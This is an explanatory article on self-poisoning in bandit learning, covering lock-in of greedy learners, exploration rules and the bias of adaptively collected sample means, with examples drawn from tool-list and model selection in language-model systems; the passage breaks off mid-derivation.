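# Self-Poisoning in Bandit Learning, Where the Policy Chooses Its Own Data

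## What is a bandit, and what does it mean for one to poison its own data?

A multi-armed bandit is a model of repeated choice under uncertainty. In each round, an algorithm picks one option from a set and sees the numerical result for that option only. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces a row of machines that pay out at different rates and can learn the rates only by playing. Medical trials were the original application. Today websites use bandit algorithms to pick headlines, advertisements and prices.

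The algorithm gets results only for the options it picks, so its choices determine what evidence it will have when it chooses again. This is usually an advantage, since a good algorithm tries plainly bad options only a few times. But it can also damage the algorithm's estimates, and this damage is informally called "self-poisoning".

### The loop

Suppose a language-model assistant can call outside tools such as a calendar, a search engine or a calculator. Showing the model every tool with every message fills the prompt and gives the model more ways to choose wrongly, so the assistant keeps three tool lists, A, B and C, and shows the model one each time. Choosing which list to show is a realistic use of a bandit. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) lists tool invocation among the decisions that bandits can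 make inside language-model systems, along with the choice of model and of inference strategy.

For each message the bandit goes through four steps:

1. A context x arrives. The context is whatever the learner has before it chooses, here the user's message.
2. The policy draws an arm a. An arm is one of the options (list A, B or C), and the policy is the rule that turns the context and past results into a choice.
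3. The learner observes a reward r for that arm: 1 if the assistant completes the task, 0 if it fails.
4. The learner updates its estimate for arm a, and the changed policy meets the next message.

The reward in step 3 is for the chosen list only. If the assistant fails with list B, the log has no entry for how it would have done with list A on the same message. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, calls this bandit feedback and contrasts it with full feedback, as when an investor who buys one stock can still see the day's price changes for all the others. Some cases fall in between. A shop that sells a song at one price learns that the customer would also have paid any lower price, but not whether they would have paid a higher one.

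Someone has to decide what counts as a reward, and the choice is rarely as simple as "task completed". The documentation page *Reward Model* describes an agent whose bandit treats each tool as an arm. A tool in the prompt gets a reward of 1 if the assistant's output refers to it and 0 if not. This reward is easy to compute, but a reference to a tool is only a rough sign that the tool helped.

The propensity, written π(a | x), is the probability that the policy chooses arm a in context x. If the policy shows list C for 18 in every 100 messages of some kind, C's propensity for that kind of message is 0.18. A careful operator logs the propensity with the context, the arm and the reward, because the policy will have changed by the next round and the number may be hard to reconstruct.

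Regret is the reward that the learner loses by not always choosing the best arm. Slivkins defines it over T rounds as

R(T) = T · μ_max − [μ(a_1) + μ(a_2) + … + μ(a_T)],

where μ(a) is the true mean reward of arm a and μ_max is the highest of these means. (With contexts, the comparison is with the best policy, since one list may suit travel bookings and another suit arithmetic.) Suppose the true success rates for one kind of message are 0.6 for list A, 0.4 for B and 0.7 for C. Each showing of A then costs 0.1 in expectation and each showing of B costs 0.3, so a thousand showings of each add up to a regret of 400 lost successes. An operator can't read this figure off the log, because the formula needs the true means and the log contains only samples. For a learner that stays on a worse arm forever, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Under a good rule it grows more slowly than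 that, and the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

### How four common rules choose

Every policy has to divide its rounds between exploitation (choosing the arm with the best record) and exploration (choosing an arm partly to learn about it). The four rules below divide them very differently. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that also works well for the tool lists. For one kind of message, list A has succeeded 600 times in 1,000 trials, list B 400 times in 1,000, and list C twice in 5.

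The greedy rule chooses the arm with the highest estimated mean, which is list A. List C's estimate is lower, but it is based on only five trials, so C could easily be the better list. The greedy rule doesn't account for this uncertainty, so it may keep choosing A indefinitely.

Epsilon-greedy makes the greedy choice with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks an arm uniformly at random. List C now gets some trials, but List B gets just as many, even though a thousand trials have almost ruled it out. Russo and colleagues criticise the rule for this waste, which gets worse as the number of arms grows. The rule still works in the long run if ε shrinks at the right speed. Slivkins shows that if ε falls roughly as t^(−1/3), where t is the number of rounds so far, expected regret grows no faster than about t^(2/3), leaving aside a logarithmic factor and the number of arms.

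UCB, short for upper confidence bound, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average and chooses the arm with the highest total. In the standard version, UCB1, the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the arm has been tried. After the 2,005 rounds in the example, the bonus is 0.12 for A and B and 1.74 for C. The totals for A, B and C are 0.72, 0.52 and 2.14, so UCB1 chooses C. If C kept succeeding 40% of the time, UCB1 would try it about 140 more times before A had the higher total.

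Thompson sampling keeps a posterior for each arm, which is a probability distribution over the arm's true mean reward given the data so far. In each round it draws one random value from each posterior and chooses the arm with the highest draw. It therefore chooses each arm with the probability that the arm is the best one, given the data and the prior. List A's posterior is a narrow peak near 0.6. List C's is wide, so its draw is sometimes higher than A's, and the algorithm explores C. It almost never chooses B, because B's draw is almost never higher than A's.

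The same record leads to these propensities in the next round (the Thompson figures are those of Russo and colleagues, the others follow from the rules):

| Rule | List A | List B | List C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 0.933 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| UCB1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.82 | about 0 | 0.18 |

Greedy choice and UCB1 involve no randomness once the record is fixed (ties aside), which is why their rows contain only zeros and ones.

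### One update, with numbers

For rewards of 0 or 1, Thompson sampling usually describes each arm with a Beta distribution. This is a distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α / (α + β), and it gets narrower as α + β grows. Beta(1, 1) is flat, and it's a common starting point when nothing speaks for one value over another. After a reward r, the learner changes the parameters of the chosen arm:

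α ← α + r, β ← β + 1 − r.

A success adds one to the chosen arm's α, and a failure adds one to its β. The other arms' parameters do not change.

List C started at Beta(1, 1) and has had two successes and three failures, so it is now at Beta(3, 4), with a mean of 3/7, or about 0.43. If the policy shows C once more, a success moves it to Beta(4, 4), with a mean of 0.5, and a failure moves it to Beta(3, 5), with a mean of 0.375. One success for list A would move it from Beta(601, 401) to Beta(602, 401), which raises its mean by 0.0004.

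The update also changes how much the learner will find out about C. Under Thompson sampling, C's propensity rises from the 0.18 in the table to about 0.29 after the success, or falls to about 0.10 after the failure. The result of one user's message, which may have gone well or badly by luck, therefore makes an almost threefold difference to C's chance of being tried next. Statisticians call such data adaptively collected, because earlier results influenced which later results the data contain.

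### The contrast with a fixed dataset

Supervised learning, the more familiar kind of machine learning, usually has no such loop. Suppose the developer of the assistant had run each of 10,000 old messages with all three lists and recorded the outcomes. Every row would then show which list worked. The developer could train a model on some rows and test it on the rest, and if the model turned out badly, use the same rows to train another. When a bandit chooses badly, by contrast, it leaves a poorer log to learn from later. Russo and colleagues draw the same distinction between standard supervised algorithms, which learn passively from historical data, and systems that generate their own training data by interacting with users.

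Hiding two of the three outcomes in every row turns the developer's table into something like a bandit log. If the developer rolls a die to choose which outcome stays visible, the visible outcomes for each list are a smaller but still fair sample of how that list performs. The sample may no longer be fair if a policy makes the choice and reacts to the rows above.

### Self-poisoning, and how it differs from an attack

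Self-poisoning occurs when a learner's own choices select or shape its data in a way that makes its estimates wrong, whether or not anyone notices. Collecting data adaptively does not count as self-poisoning by itself, since every bandit does that and many find the best arm.

Practitioners use the term "self-poisoning", but it has no fixed technical meaning. tianpan.co's *Training Data Self-Poisoning* (2026) uses it for a deployed recommender whose suggestions determine what users can click, and therefore what the next version of the model learns from. In its example, the model never shows a certain user any jazz, and retraining then treats the missing clicks as a sign that the user dislikes jazz. A bandit with the Beta update would not make that mistake, because it leaves the estimate for an unshown arm unchanged, but it would have no evidence about jazz. *The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary*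 (2026), a field report from a small business, uses the term for a different loop, in which an AI agent writes notes into a file and later reads them back as input. As the report describes it, that loop does not involve a bandit.

In computer security, "poisoning" has an older and more settled meaning, which is that an outsider tampers with a learner's training data. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, study an attacker who adds e to the true reward r, choosing e to push the bandit towards a worse arm. In one version, the attacker alters a stored batch of rewards before the bandit's next update, as might happen on a news site that collects clicks by day and retrains at night. In another, the attacker sits between the bandit and its environment and alters rewards one at a time. This second attack can make regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds,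 while the total size of the alterations grows only logarithmically. *Learning to Attack* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) presents an attack that alters the contexts instead of the rewards.

An attack and self-poisoning may look the same from outside, since in both cases the bandit favours an arm it shouldn't, but they have different causes and remedies. An attack leaves false entries in the data, and an operator can in principle keep the attacker out or find those entries. In a self-poisoned log, every entry can be accurate. The policy did show list A, and the assistant did complete the task. The problem is which entries exist, or how the operator interprets them, so searching for tampering won't reveal it.

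A bandit can poison its own data in four ways:

- A few unlucky early results can push an arm's estimate so low that the policy stops choosing the arm, and the evidence that would correct the estimate never arrives.
- Since past results influence how many trials an arm gets, the average reward in its record can differ systematically from its true mean.
- What the policy shows people can change what they later ask for or click on, so that later rewards partly measure habits that the policy helped to form.
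- Some rewards carry no information about the choice, as when a user writes "thanks" and the bandit records a failure for whichever tool list the model had in front of it.

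## Why can a learner settle on a worse option and never find out?

Suppose the assistant has used one tool list long enough for its operator to know that the list's success rate is 0.5. The developer now adds a second list. Its true success rate is 0.6, but nobody knows that yet. A greedy learner tries the new list and goes back to the old one if the new list's average success rate ever drops below 0.5.

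The new list fails on its first message with probability 0.4. Its average is then 0, and the learner drops it. If the first message succeeds, a few later failures can still pull the average below 0.5. Overall, the learner drops the better list with probability 2/3.

### Where the two-thirds comes from

We can give the new list a score that starts at 0, goes up by one with each success and down by one with each failure. The average is at least 0.5 exactly when the score is at least 0, so the learner drops the list when the score first reaches −1. This is the gambler's ruin problem of finding the chance that a gambler who bets one coin at a time goes broke.

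Let h be the probability that the score ever falls one point below its present value. With probability 0.4 this happens on the next message. With probability 0.6 the score rises by one instead, and it then has to fall by two points. That has probability h², because each one-point fall is a fresh copy of the same problem. So

h = 0.4 + 0.6 h²,

which has the solutions 1 and 2/3. The solution 1 can't be right here. If every one-point fall were certain, the score would sink without limit, whereas a score that gains 0.2 per message on average drifts upwards. That leaves h = 2/3.

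The learner is most likely to drop the list early. It does so at the first message with probability 0.4, at the third with probability 0.096 (a success and then two failures) and at the fifth with probability 0.046. Learners that drop the list do so after five messages on average.

### Why more rounds do not help

Once the learner drops the new list, that list's record never changes again, even if it contains only a single failure. The learner then loses 0.1 successes per round, or about 1,000 extra failed tasks in 10,000 rounds and 10,000 in 100,000. Averaged over all learners, including the lucky third that keep the new list, the expected loss is about 0.067 per round. More data would normally shrink the error, but the learner now collects data only about the old list.

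A longer trial period helps. If the learner has to try the new list ten times before it may drop it, the probability of ending up on the old list falls from 0.67 to 0.41. With a hundred required trials, it falls to about 0.035. But learners that end up on the old list never leave it, so expected regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A smaller gap between the lists would also require a longer trial.

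Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, prove a general version of this for a greedy learner choosing between two arms with unknown means, starting with N samples of each. If the gap between the arms is small compared with 1/√N, the probability that the learner never again picks the better arm is at least on the order of 1/√N. The textbook example of a stuck learner is much weaker because it relies on every starting sample of the better arm being a failure, which becomes exponentially unlikely as N grows.

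Overestimating an option does less harm. Suppose the new list's true rate is 0.4, and a lucky start makes it look better than the old one. The learner keeps using it, so the score drifts downwards and is certain to reach −1. On average, this takes five messages and loses half a task. The learner corrects an overestimate because it keeps using the arm and collecting data on it. When it underestimates an arm, it stops collecting the data that could correct the estimate, which also pushes the averages in the log downwards.

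Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, trace this failure to a decoy, an alternative set of mean rewards that the learner cannot rule out in advance. The decoy's best arm is not truly the best, but that arm has the same mean reward in the decoy as in reality. In the example, the decoy is "old list 0.5, new list 0.4". A learner that uses only the old list sees a rate of 0.5, which fits the decoy and the truth equally well. For problems with a finite set of possible reward functions, they prove that if a decoy exists, a greedy learner that starts with one sample per arm has a positive probability of getting stuck forever. If no decoy exists, its regret grows only logarithmically. When the new list's true rate is 0.4, there is no decoy, because a learner that measures that rate accurately can see that it is below the known 0.5.

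### How exploration breaks the trap

UCB1, the optimistic rule, avoids getting stuck through its bonus of √(2 ln t / n), where t is the round and n is the arm's number of trials. By the second round, a new list with one failure in one trial has a bonus of 1.18, well above the old list's 0.5, so UCB1 tries it again. Because ln t keeps growing while n stays fixed for an unused arm, that arm's bonus rises until the learner tries it again, however bad its record. But UCB1 also uses many trials on arms that really are worse. If the new list's true average were 0.4, UCB1 would use it roughly 1,840 times in the first 10,000 rounds.

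A bonus that doesn't grow with time can still leave the learner stuck on the worse option. Suppose the bonus is √(1/n). After five straight failures the new list's total is 0.447, and nothing will raise it to 0.5. A list with a true rate of 0.6 starts with five failures about 1% of the time. Banihashem and colleagues analyse all rules that value an arm somewhere within √(η/n) of its average, for a fixed number η. The failure probability may shrink exponentially as η grows, but no faster, so for any fixed η regret stays proportional to the number of rounds. UCB1 avoids this because its equivalent of η grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Pessimistic rules, which value an arm below its average, do no better than greedy ones in this analysis.

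Thompson sampling can recover from early failures because it chooses between options using random draws. If the new list starts at Beta(1, 1), one failure moves it to Beta(1, 2). A draw from that distribution exceeds 0.5 with probability 1/4, so the list still has a chance of getting the next message. After five straight failures its propensity is 1/64, which makes trials rare but doesn't stop them.

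With epsilon-greedy and ε = 0.1, a list that has fallen out of favour still gets one message in twenty. After a failure on the first message, its score has to climb by one point for the average to reach 0.5 again. That takes five more trials on average, or about 100 rounds. The weakness of a fixed rate is that it never falls. Once the learner has found the better list, it still uses the old one in one round out of twenty, and loses 50 tasks in every 10,000 rounds. This loss also grows in proportion to time, though at less than a tenth of the greedy learner's expected rate. (The random share of traffic has a second use, as a check on whether the loop is working.)

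### How much exploration is unavoidable

Now suppose that both success rates are unknown. In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a lower bound on how often a good learner must use a worse arm. If N(T) is the number of times it uses an arm with mean μ in T rounds, then

lim inf E[N(T)] / ln T ≥ 1 / KL(μ, μ_max) as T → ∞.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data can tell two distributions apart. For rewards of 0 or 1 it is

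KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

For means of 0.5 and 0.6, the divergence is 0.0204. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.21, so the formula suggests about 9.21 / 0.0204 = 451 uses of the worse arm in 10,000 rounds. That means about 45 fewer successes than always using the better arm. For a million rounds, the formula suggests only about 677 uses.

The bound exists because an arm with a record of about 0.5 might really be the better one and have had a run of bad luck. If its true mean is 0.6, the chance of such a record over n trials is roughly e^(−n · KL), which is one in 10,000 at n = 451. A learner that stopped trying the arm much sooner would be wrong too often when the arm really is better.

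Two qualifications matter in practice. The bound is a statement about the limit, so 450 is a guide for a run of 10,000 rounds and not a strict minimum. It also covers only "consistent" algorithms, whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every problem in the class. Greedy learning isn't consistent. It can use the worse arm far less than 450 times when it is lucky, but it may use it for ever when it isn't. (The bound doesn't apply to the opening example, where the learner already knows the old list's rate and has nothing to learn from using it.)

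### The case against deliberate exploration

In each of those 450 rounds, someone sent a message and got the worse list. Slivkins and colleagues point out that exploration burdens the current user while mostly benefiting later users, which may be unfair. Exploration also takes engineering work that a system without it doesn't need. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017) write in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* that in medicine, it may be unethical to give a patient anything but the treatment that currently looks best. In marketing, an unsuitable experimental advertisement can lose a customer permanently.

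Their alternative is to let the variety of the users do the exploring. Each person arrives with a vector of features X, and the expected reward of arm i is a linear function of these features, Xᵀβ_i, with unknown β_i. The key assumption is "covariate diversity": for some constant λ₀ > 0 and every vector u,

λ_min( E[ X Xᵀ · 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} ] ) ≥ λ₀,

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue and 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. With two arms, a greedy learner splits people into two halves according to which arm looks better for them. The assumption guarantees that each half, wherever the learner draws the line, contains people who vary in every direction. Both arms therefore keep receiving useful data. Under this assumption and some standard ones, Bastani and colleagues prove that the greedy learner's regret grows at the best possible rate.

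For example, let X be +1 for a travel message and −1 for an arithmetic message, and let each list's success rate be 0.5 + β_i X. List 1 truly succeeds on 60% of travel messages and 40% of arithmetic messages, and list 2 does the reverse. If the learner has the lists reversed, it sends travel messages to list 2 and arithmetic messages to list 1, and both lists fail 60% of the time. Fitting the linear formula to these results gives correct estimates for both kinds of message, so the learner corrects its mistake without deliberately experimenting.

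The example works because no list is better for everyone. If the features include a constant, which is the natural way to let one list be better for everyone, there is a u for which Xᵀu is negative for every person. The expectation is then zero and the condition fails. This happens in the opening example, where every message looks the same to the learner. The guarantee also weakens with more than two arms, because some arm may not look best for anyone. In that case, Bastani and colleagues show only that greedy learning succeeds with some probability.

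They also propose a compromise called Greedy-First, which starts greedily and uses the observed features and rewards to test whether its estimates are improving as fast as they should. If they aren't, it switches to an ordinary exploring algorithm. Greedy-First explores less on average than an algorithm that always explores, with the same long-run guarantee.

Some empirical evidence supports leaving exploration out. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison by Bietti and co-authors on 524 public datasets, in which the greedy algorithm had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of them. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) proves that when the diversity conditions hold, greedy learning almost matches the best rate of Bayesian regret (regret averaged over a prior) that any algorithm could reach on the same problem.

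Results from Slivkins and colleagues suggest that these conditions are special. When they apply their decoy test to common families of problems without contexts, greedy learning fails on almost all instances of most families. With contexts, the outcome depends on how rewards relate to the features. Bastani and colleagues found that greedy learning can succeed when the relation is linear and the contexts are diverse. If the learner may assume only that similar contexts and arms have similar rewards, greedy learning again fails on almost all instances. The learner can then infer little about travel messages from data on arithmetic messages, so a variety of users no longer substitutes for deliberate exploration. Slivkins and colleagues add that where greedy learning succeeds in their setting, almost any sensible algorithm would too.

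In these results, "fails" means that the learner gets stuck with some positive probability, which can be tiny. An operator who has a few thousand rounds and strongly objects to experimenting on users could reasonably accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of lock-in. But the chance can also be large, as in the opening example, where it is two-thirds.

### When users make the choices

A crowd of people can behave like a greedy bandit learner even when no algorithm chooses for them. This happens when people read reviews, pick whatever looks best and leave reviews of their own, with each person choosing once and thinking only of their own result. Banihashem and colleagues call this setting bandit social learning, and their lock-in results apply to it directly. They also find that a few optimists can do much of the exploring for everyone else. If a share q of the people are optimists who value each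 arm at its average plus √(η/n), regret is at most of the order of T · e^(−cη) + η/q, where T is the number of people and c is a constant. A small q increases only the second term, which doesn't grow with T.

Lock-in can happen even when each person chooses several times and so has a selfish reason to experiment. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) shows this in a model where each person makes a fixed number m of consecutive choices between two arms, with a small penalty for each try and the option to skip. Lock-in has positive probability, and Bayesian regret grows in proportion to the number of people, whether people care about the total of their m results, the best one or the worst one.

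Suppose users choose between the tool lists themselves. Each user makes three requests, starts with a Beta(1, 1) prior for the new list and sees all earlier results. The first user tries the new list, because a success would be useful for the other two requests. If it fails, the posterior is Beta(1, 2), with a mean of 1/3. The next user can then expect 1.5 successes from the old list, but only 1.35 from the best plan that starts with the new one, so nobody tries the new list again. The chance of lock-in is therefore at least 0.4, even though the first user explored.

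This failure doesn't occur if each arm always pays the same amount and people care only about their best result, because the first person with two tries samples both arms and finds out which pays more. The proven lower bound on the failure probability shrinks exponentially as m grows, but Banihashem and colleagues leave open how fast the true probability falls.

### Getting the missing evidence in language-model systems

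Bandits inside language-model agents often have short runs and noisy rewards, so the choice of exploration rule may matter little. In *AEL*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) use Thompson sampling to choose among five policies for retrieving an agent's past experience while the agent manages a share portfolio. They also replayed the training rewards under other rules. Thompson sampling averaged 0.490, the same as taking the five policies in turn, while UCB1 averaged 0.494 and epsilon-greedy 0.516, a spread of under 3 percentage points. Always using the best policy in hindsight for each run gave 0.547.

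A training run has only 140 episodes, which probably explains much of this. The worst policy averaged 0.451 and the best fixed one 0.523. If rewards were all 0 or 1, the Lai–Robbins formula gives about 480 trials to tell even those two apart. AEL's rewards are graded, which may make the task easier. Xu and colleagues argue that Thompson sampling is useful in the full system because it gives newly invented policies a fair trial. But their end-to-end portfolio runs compare it only with fixed policies, so they don't show that it beats another bandit rule.

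Another of their ablations looks more like lock-in. When they removed a 15-episode warm-up, the Sharpe ratio (return relative to volatility) fell from 2.13 to 1.25. They attribute the fall to noisy early rewards that corrupted the posteriors "irreversibly" and made the bandit settle on a worse policy too soon, though the ablation doesn't isolate the cause. "Irreversibly" is too strong in theory, because Thompson sampling never rules an arm out, but 140 episodes may leave too little time to recover.

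If live exploration is slow and costly, an operator can collect the missing evidence before deployment. Bao, Tian and colleagues (2026) do this in *OrcaRouter*, a system that picks which language model should answer each request. They run every candidate model on a curated set of prompts, so the bandit starts with a result for every arm on every prompt in the set. After deployment, it can keep learning from the chosen model's results alone.

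They tested ten models on RouterArena, a public benchmark of 8,400 queries with a score that combines accuracy and cost:

| Strategy | Score |
|---|---|
| Always the same model (DeepSeek-chat) | 70.31 |
| Four bandits without the full test, trained on one result per prompt | 69.81 to 70.74 |
| OrcaRouter as submitted | 72.08 |
| Best model for each query, in hindsight | 80.72 |

The bandits that received one result per prompt did hardly better than always choosing the same model. One of them, a version of Thompson sampling, sent 73% of queries to a single model and used only about two of the ten. The submitted system did better, but it had also trained on extra prompts, so the full test can't explain the whole difference. These are the developer's own figures. The method also requires ongoing work, since each new model has to be run on the curated set before it can be considered on equal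 terms with the others.

*Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where ratings are scarce. Users rarely rate answers, so the operator has to pay a person or a stronger model to do it, and can afford only m ratings in T rounds. The paper's algorithm, LimBanFeed, picks models with an optimistic bonus. Each time a model has answered another T/m prompts, the algorithm requests a rating for one of that model's past answers. It chooses the prompt x that maximises det(V + x xᵀ), where V summarises the prompts already rated for that model. In effect, this is the prompt that differs most from those already rated.

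In a simulation with six models and 60,000 prompts, this choice cut regret from 2,091 to 1,568 with 20,000 ratings, compared with always rating the current answer. With 1,000 ratings, the gain was only about 5%. Rating all six models on the same prompt helped far more. A sister algorithm that did this for 1,000 prompts, using 6,000 ratings, had a regret of 673, while LimBanFeed had 1,839 with 10,000 ratings. The sister algorithm chooses greedily and needs no bonus, because it gets evidence about every model whichever one it picks. LimBanFeed can request ratings only for answers that a model has already given, so it still needs the bonus to make sure that neglected models give some answers to rate.

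## Are the averages a bandit records too low or too high?

Toss a fair coin once, and toss it a second time only if it comes up heads. Then write down the proportion of heads. Half the time the first toss is tails, and the proportion is 0. A quarter of the time the tosses are heads and then tails, which gives 0.5, and a quarter of the time they are both heads, which gives 1. The expected proportion is

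0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.375.

The coin is fair and the record includes every toss, but the average is still too low by 0.125. This is because more data follows a good first result and tends to pull the average back towards 0.5, while no more data follows a bad one, so the average stays low.

Bandit learners treat their arms in much the same way. The new tool list has a true success rate of 0.6, but in the long run the greedy learner from the last section records an expected average of only about 0.31 for it. The lucky third of learners that keep the list record an average close to 0.6, while the two-thirds that drop it record an average of 0.16.

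### Where the bias comes from

A pull is one use of an arm. An arm's sample mean is m = S/N, where N is the number of times it was pulled and S is the total reward from those pulls. The bias of m is E[m] − μ, where μ is the arm's true mean.

The learner decides on each pull before it sees the result. Each pull therefore adds μ to the total in expectation, whatever led the learner to make it, and so E[S] = μ E[N]. Since S = mN, the covariance between the sample mean and the number of pulls is

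Cov(m, N) = E[mN] − E[m] E[N] = μ E[N] − E[m] E[N].

Dividing by −E[N] gives

E[m] − μ = −Cov(m, N) / E[N].

For the coin, the expected number of tosses is 1.5 and the expected number of heads is 0.75. The covariance is 0.75 − 0.375 × 1.5 = 0.1875, so the bias is −0.1875 / 1.5 = −0.125, as found above.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, prove that the identity also holds if the results determine when the experiment ends, as long as the expected number of pulls is finite. An average is therefore too low when good results lead to more pulls, and too high when they lead to fewer. If the number of pulls is fixed in advance, the covariance is zero and the average is unbiased.

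If a thousand people follow the coin rule, they will make about 1,500 tosses and see about 750 heads, so the pooled proportion is right. Averaging the thousand individual proportions introduces the error, because it counts a person who stopped after one tail as much as a person who tossed twice. An operator who runs a separate bandit for each user can avoid this error by dividing total rewards by total pulls, provided the arm works equally well for all users. An operator with a single bandit can't do this because there is only one proportion per arm.

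### What the common rules do

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that a wide class of learners underestimates every arm on average, including the best one. They assume that each arm has a finite mean and that the learner meets two conditions:

- **Exploit:** if the learner would choose an arm with a given average, it would also choose that arm with a higher average, when the number of pulls and everything else stay the same.
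- **Independence of irrelevant options:** when the learner passes over an arm, that arm's results have no influence on which other arm it chooses.

Under these two conditions, the expected sample mean of each arm at any round fixed in advance is at most its true mean. The two are equal only if an arm's own results don't affect how often the learner pulls it. With two arms, the Exploit condition alone is enough. Greedy choice, epsilon-greedy, UCB-type rules and Thompson sampling with the usual priors satisfy both conditions.

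A three-round example shows how the bias divides between arms. A greedy learner tries two tool lists once each and gives the third message to the list with the better result, or to list 1 if they tie. For success rates μ₁ and μ₂, Nie and colleagues derive the biases

−½ μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂ for list 1 and −½ μ₂(1 − μ₂)(1 − μ₁) for list 2.

With rates of 0.7 and 0.6, list 1's average is too low by 0.063 and list 2's by 0.036, so the better list has the larger bias.

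They also simulated longer runs with two arms, whose rewards were normally distributed with true means of 1 and 0.75 and a variance of 1. The table shows how often the averages were too low after 100 rounds, over 10,000 runs of each rule. lil' UCB is a variant of UCB with a different bonus. The last row shows what two independent, unbiased averages with symmetric errors would give.

| Rule | Both too low | One too low | Neither too low |
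|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39% | 50% | 11% |
| Thompson sampling | 32% | 51% | 17% |
| lil' UCB | 29% | 51% | 20% |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 29% | 51% | 20% |
| No bias | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The bias can be large in short runs. After 16 rounds on the same two arms, it was −0.32 for greedy choice, −0.29 for lil' UCB and −0.25 for epsilon-greedy. The true difference between the arms is only 0.25. After 1,000 rounds, the greedy learner's bias was still −0.20 because it never returned to the arms it had dropped, but epsilon-greedy's bias nearly disappears in long runs.

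The bias also depends on how far apart the arms' means are. Nie and colleagues ran lil' UCB on three arms with means of 2, 1.5 and 1, then doubled and tripled these means to widen the gaps. As the gaps widened, the second-best arm's bias grew, while the worst arm's bias first grew and then shrank. They suggest that a bad result matters most when an arm is a moderate distance behind the leader, because an arm close to the leader soon gets another pull, and an arm far behind would get few pulls even after a good result.

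### Stopping and reporting push the other way

This theorem applies to an arm and a round fixed in advance. In practice, people often stop a trial when the results look good and then report the winning arm's average. Shin and colleagues show that both habits push the average up.

Suppose someone tosses the fair coin until the first heads. If that takes N tosses, the proportion of heads is 1/N. Its expected value is ln 2, or about 0.69, which is too high by 0.19. The covariance identity still applies, but the covariance has changed sign because longer runs now have a lower proportion of heads.

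To treat all these cases together, Shin and colleagues imagine a table, filled in before the experiment starts, that holds every result each arm would give if the learner pulled it. They then ask what would happen if one entry for an arm were higher:

- Sampling is "optimistic" if the learner would have pulled that arm at least as often by any given round. This makes the arm's average too low.
- Stopping is optimistic if the experiment would have ended no later. This makes the average too high.
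- Choosing is optimistic if the arm would still be the reported one whenever it was before. This also makes the average too high.

Each of these results assumes that the other two parts of the procedure don't depend on the data. When several parts do, the theorem uses a single quantity for each arm, which is 1/N if the arm is the reported one and 0 otherwise. The reported average is too high if a higher entry for the arm can only raise this quantity, and too low if a higher entry can only lower it. Some procedures meet neither condition, and the theorem doesn't determine the direction of their bias.

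Reporting only the best result tends to overstate how good the winner is, an effect known as the winner's curse. If two tool lists each succeed half the time and each is tried once, each list's result is right on average, with an expected value of 0.5. But the better of the two results is 1 unless both lists fail, so its expected value is 0.75.

Now add a greedy third message, as in the three-round example. There are four equally likely pairs of first results:

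| First results (list 1, list 2) | Expected final average, list 1 | Expected final average, list 2 | Expected higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Success, failure | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Failure, success | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Failure, failure | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Mean of the four | 0.4375 | 0.4375 | 0.6875 |

The average for each list is too low, but the average for the winning list in the same log is much too high. Both can be true because the winner differs from run to run and tends to be the list with lucky results. The extra message reduced the winner's curse slightly, from 0.75 to 0.6875.

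A similar result holds for a version of lil' UCB that searches for the best arm, stops when one arm has many more pulls than all the others combined, and reports that arm. Its sampling pushes averages down while its stopping and reporting push them up, so the net direction isn't obvious. Shin and colleagues prove that the reported arm's average is too high in expectation, for any number of arms and any reward distributions with finite means. In their simulations, the overestimate was larger when the arms were further apart, because the search ended sooner and left fewer results to average.

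An ordinary comparison of two options can be biased in the same way. Suppose an operator alternates between a new list and an old one and stops as soon as the new list is ahead by a set margin. The new list's average is then too high and the old list's is too low, so the measured improvement is too large. This happens even if the two lists are equally good.

### How slowly the bias fades under UCB

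The sign of the bias doesn't tell an operator whether it is big enough to worry about. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, work out its size for UCB-type rules in long runs. They measure the error in an arm's average with the Z-statistic,

Z = √N (m − μ) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the arm's rewards. Z is the error in units of the standard error, the typical random error of an average of N results. With a number of pulls fixed in advance, its expected value is zero.

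Their formula depends on what they call the effective exploration rate, Γ. UCB-type rules rank arms by an index I(m, n), which depends on the arm's average m and its number of pulls n. The effective exploration rate is

Γ = −2 n^(3/2) · (∂I/∂n) / (∂I/∂m).

Γ measures how little the learner reacts to luck. If an arm's average rises by about 1/√n through chance, the arm gets roughly 2n/Γ extra pulls before its index returns to its previous value. When Γ is large, the number of pulls therefore depends only weakly on the average, and by the covariance identity the bias is small. For an index of the form m + f/√n, Γ is f. For UCB1, it is √(2 ln T), where T is the total number of rounds.

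As T grows, the expected Z-statistic of an arm satisfies

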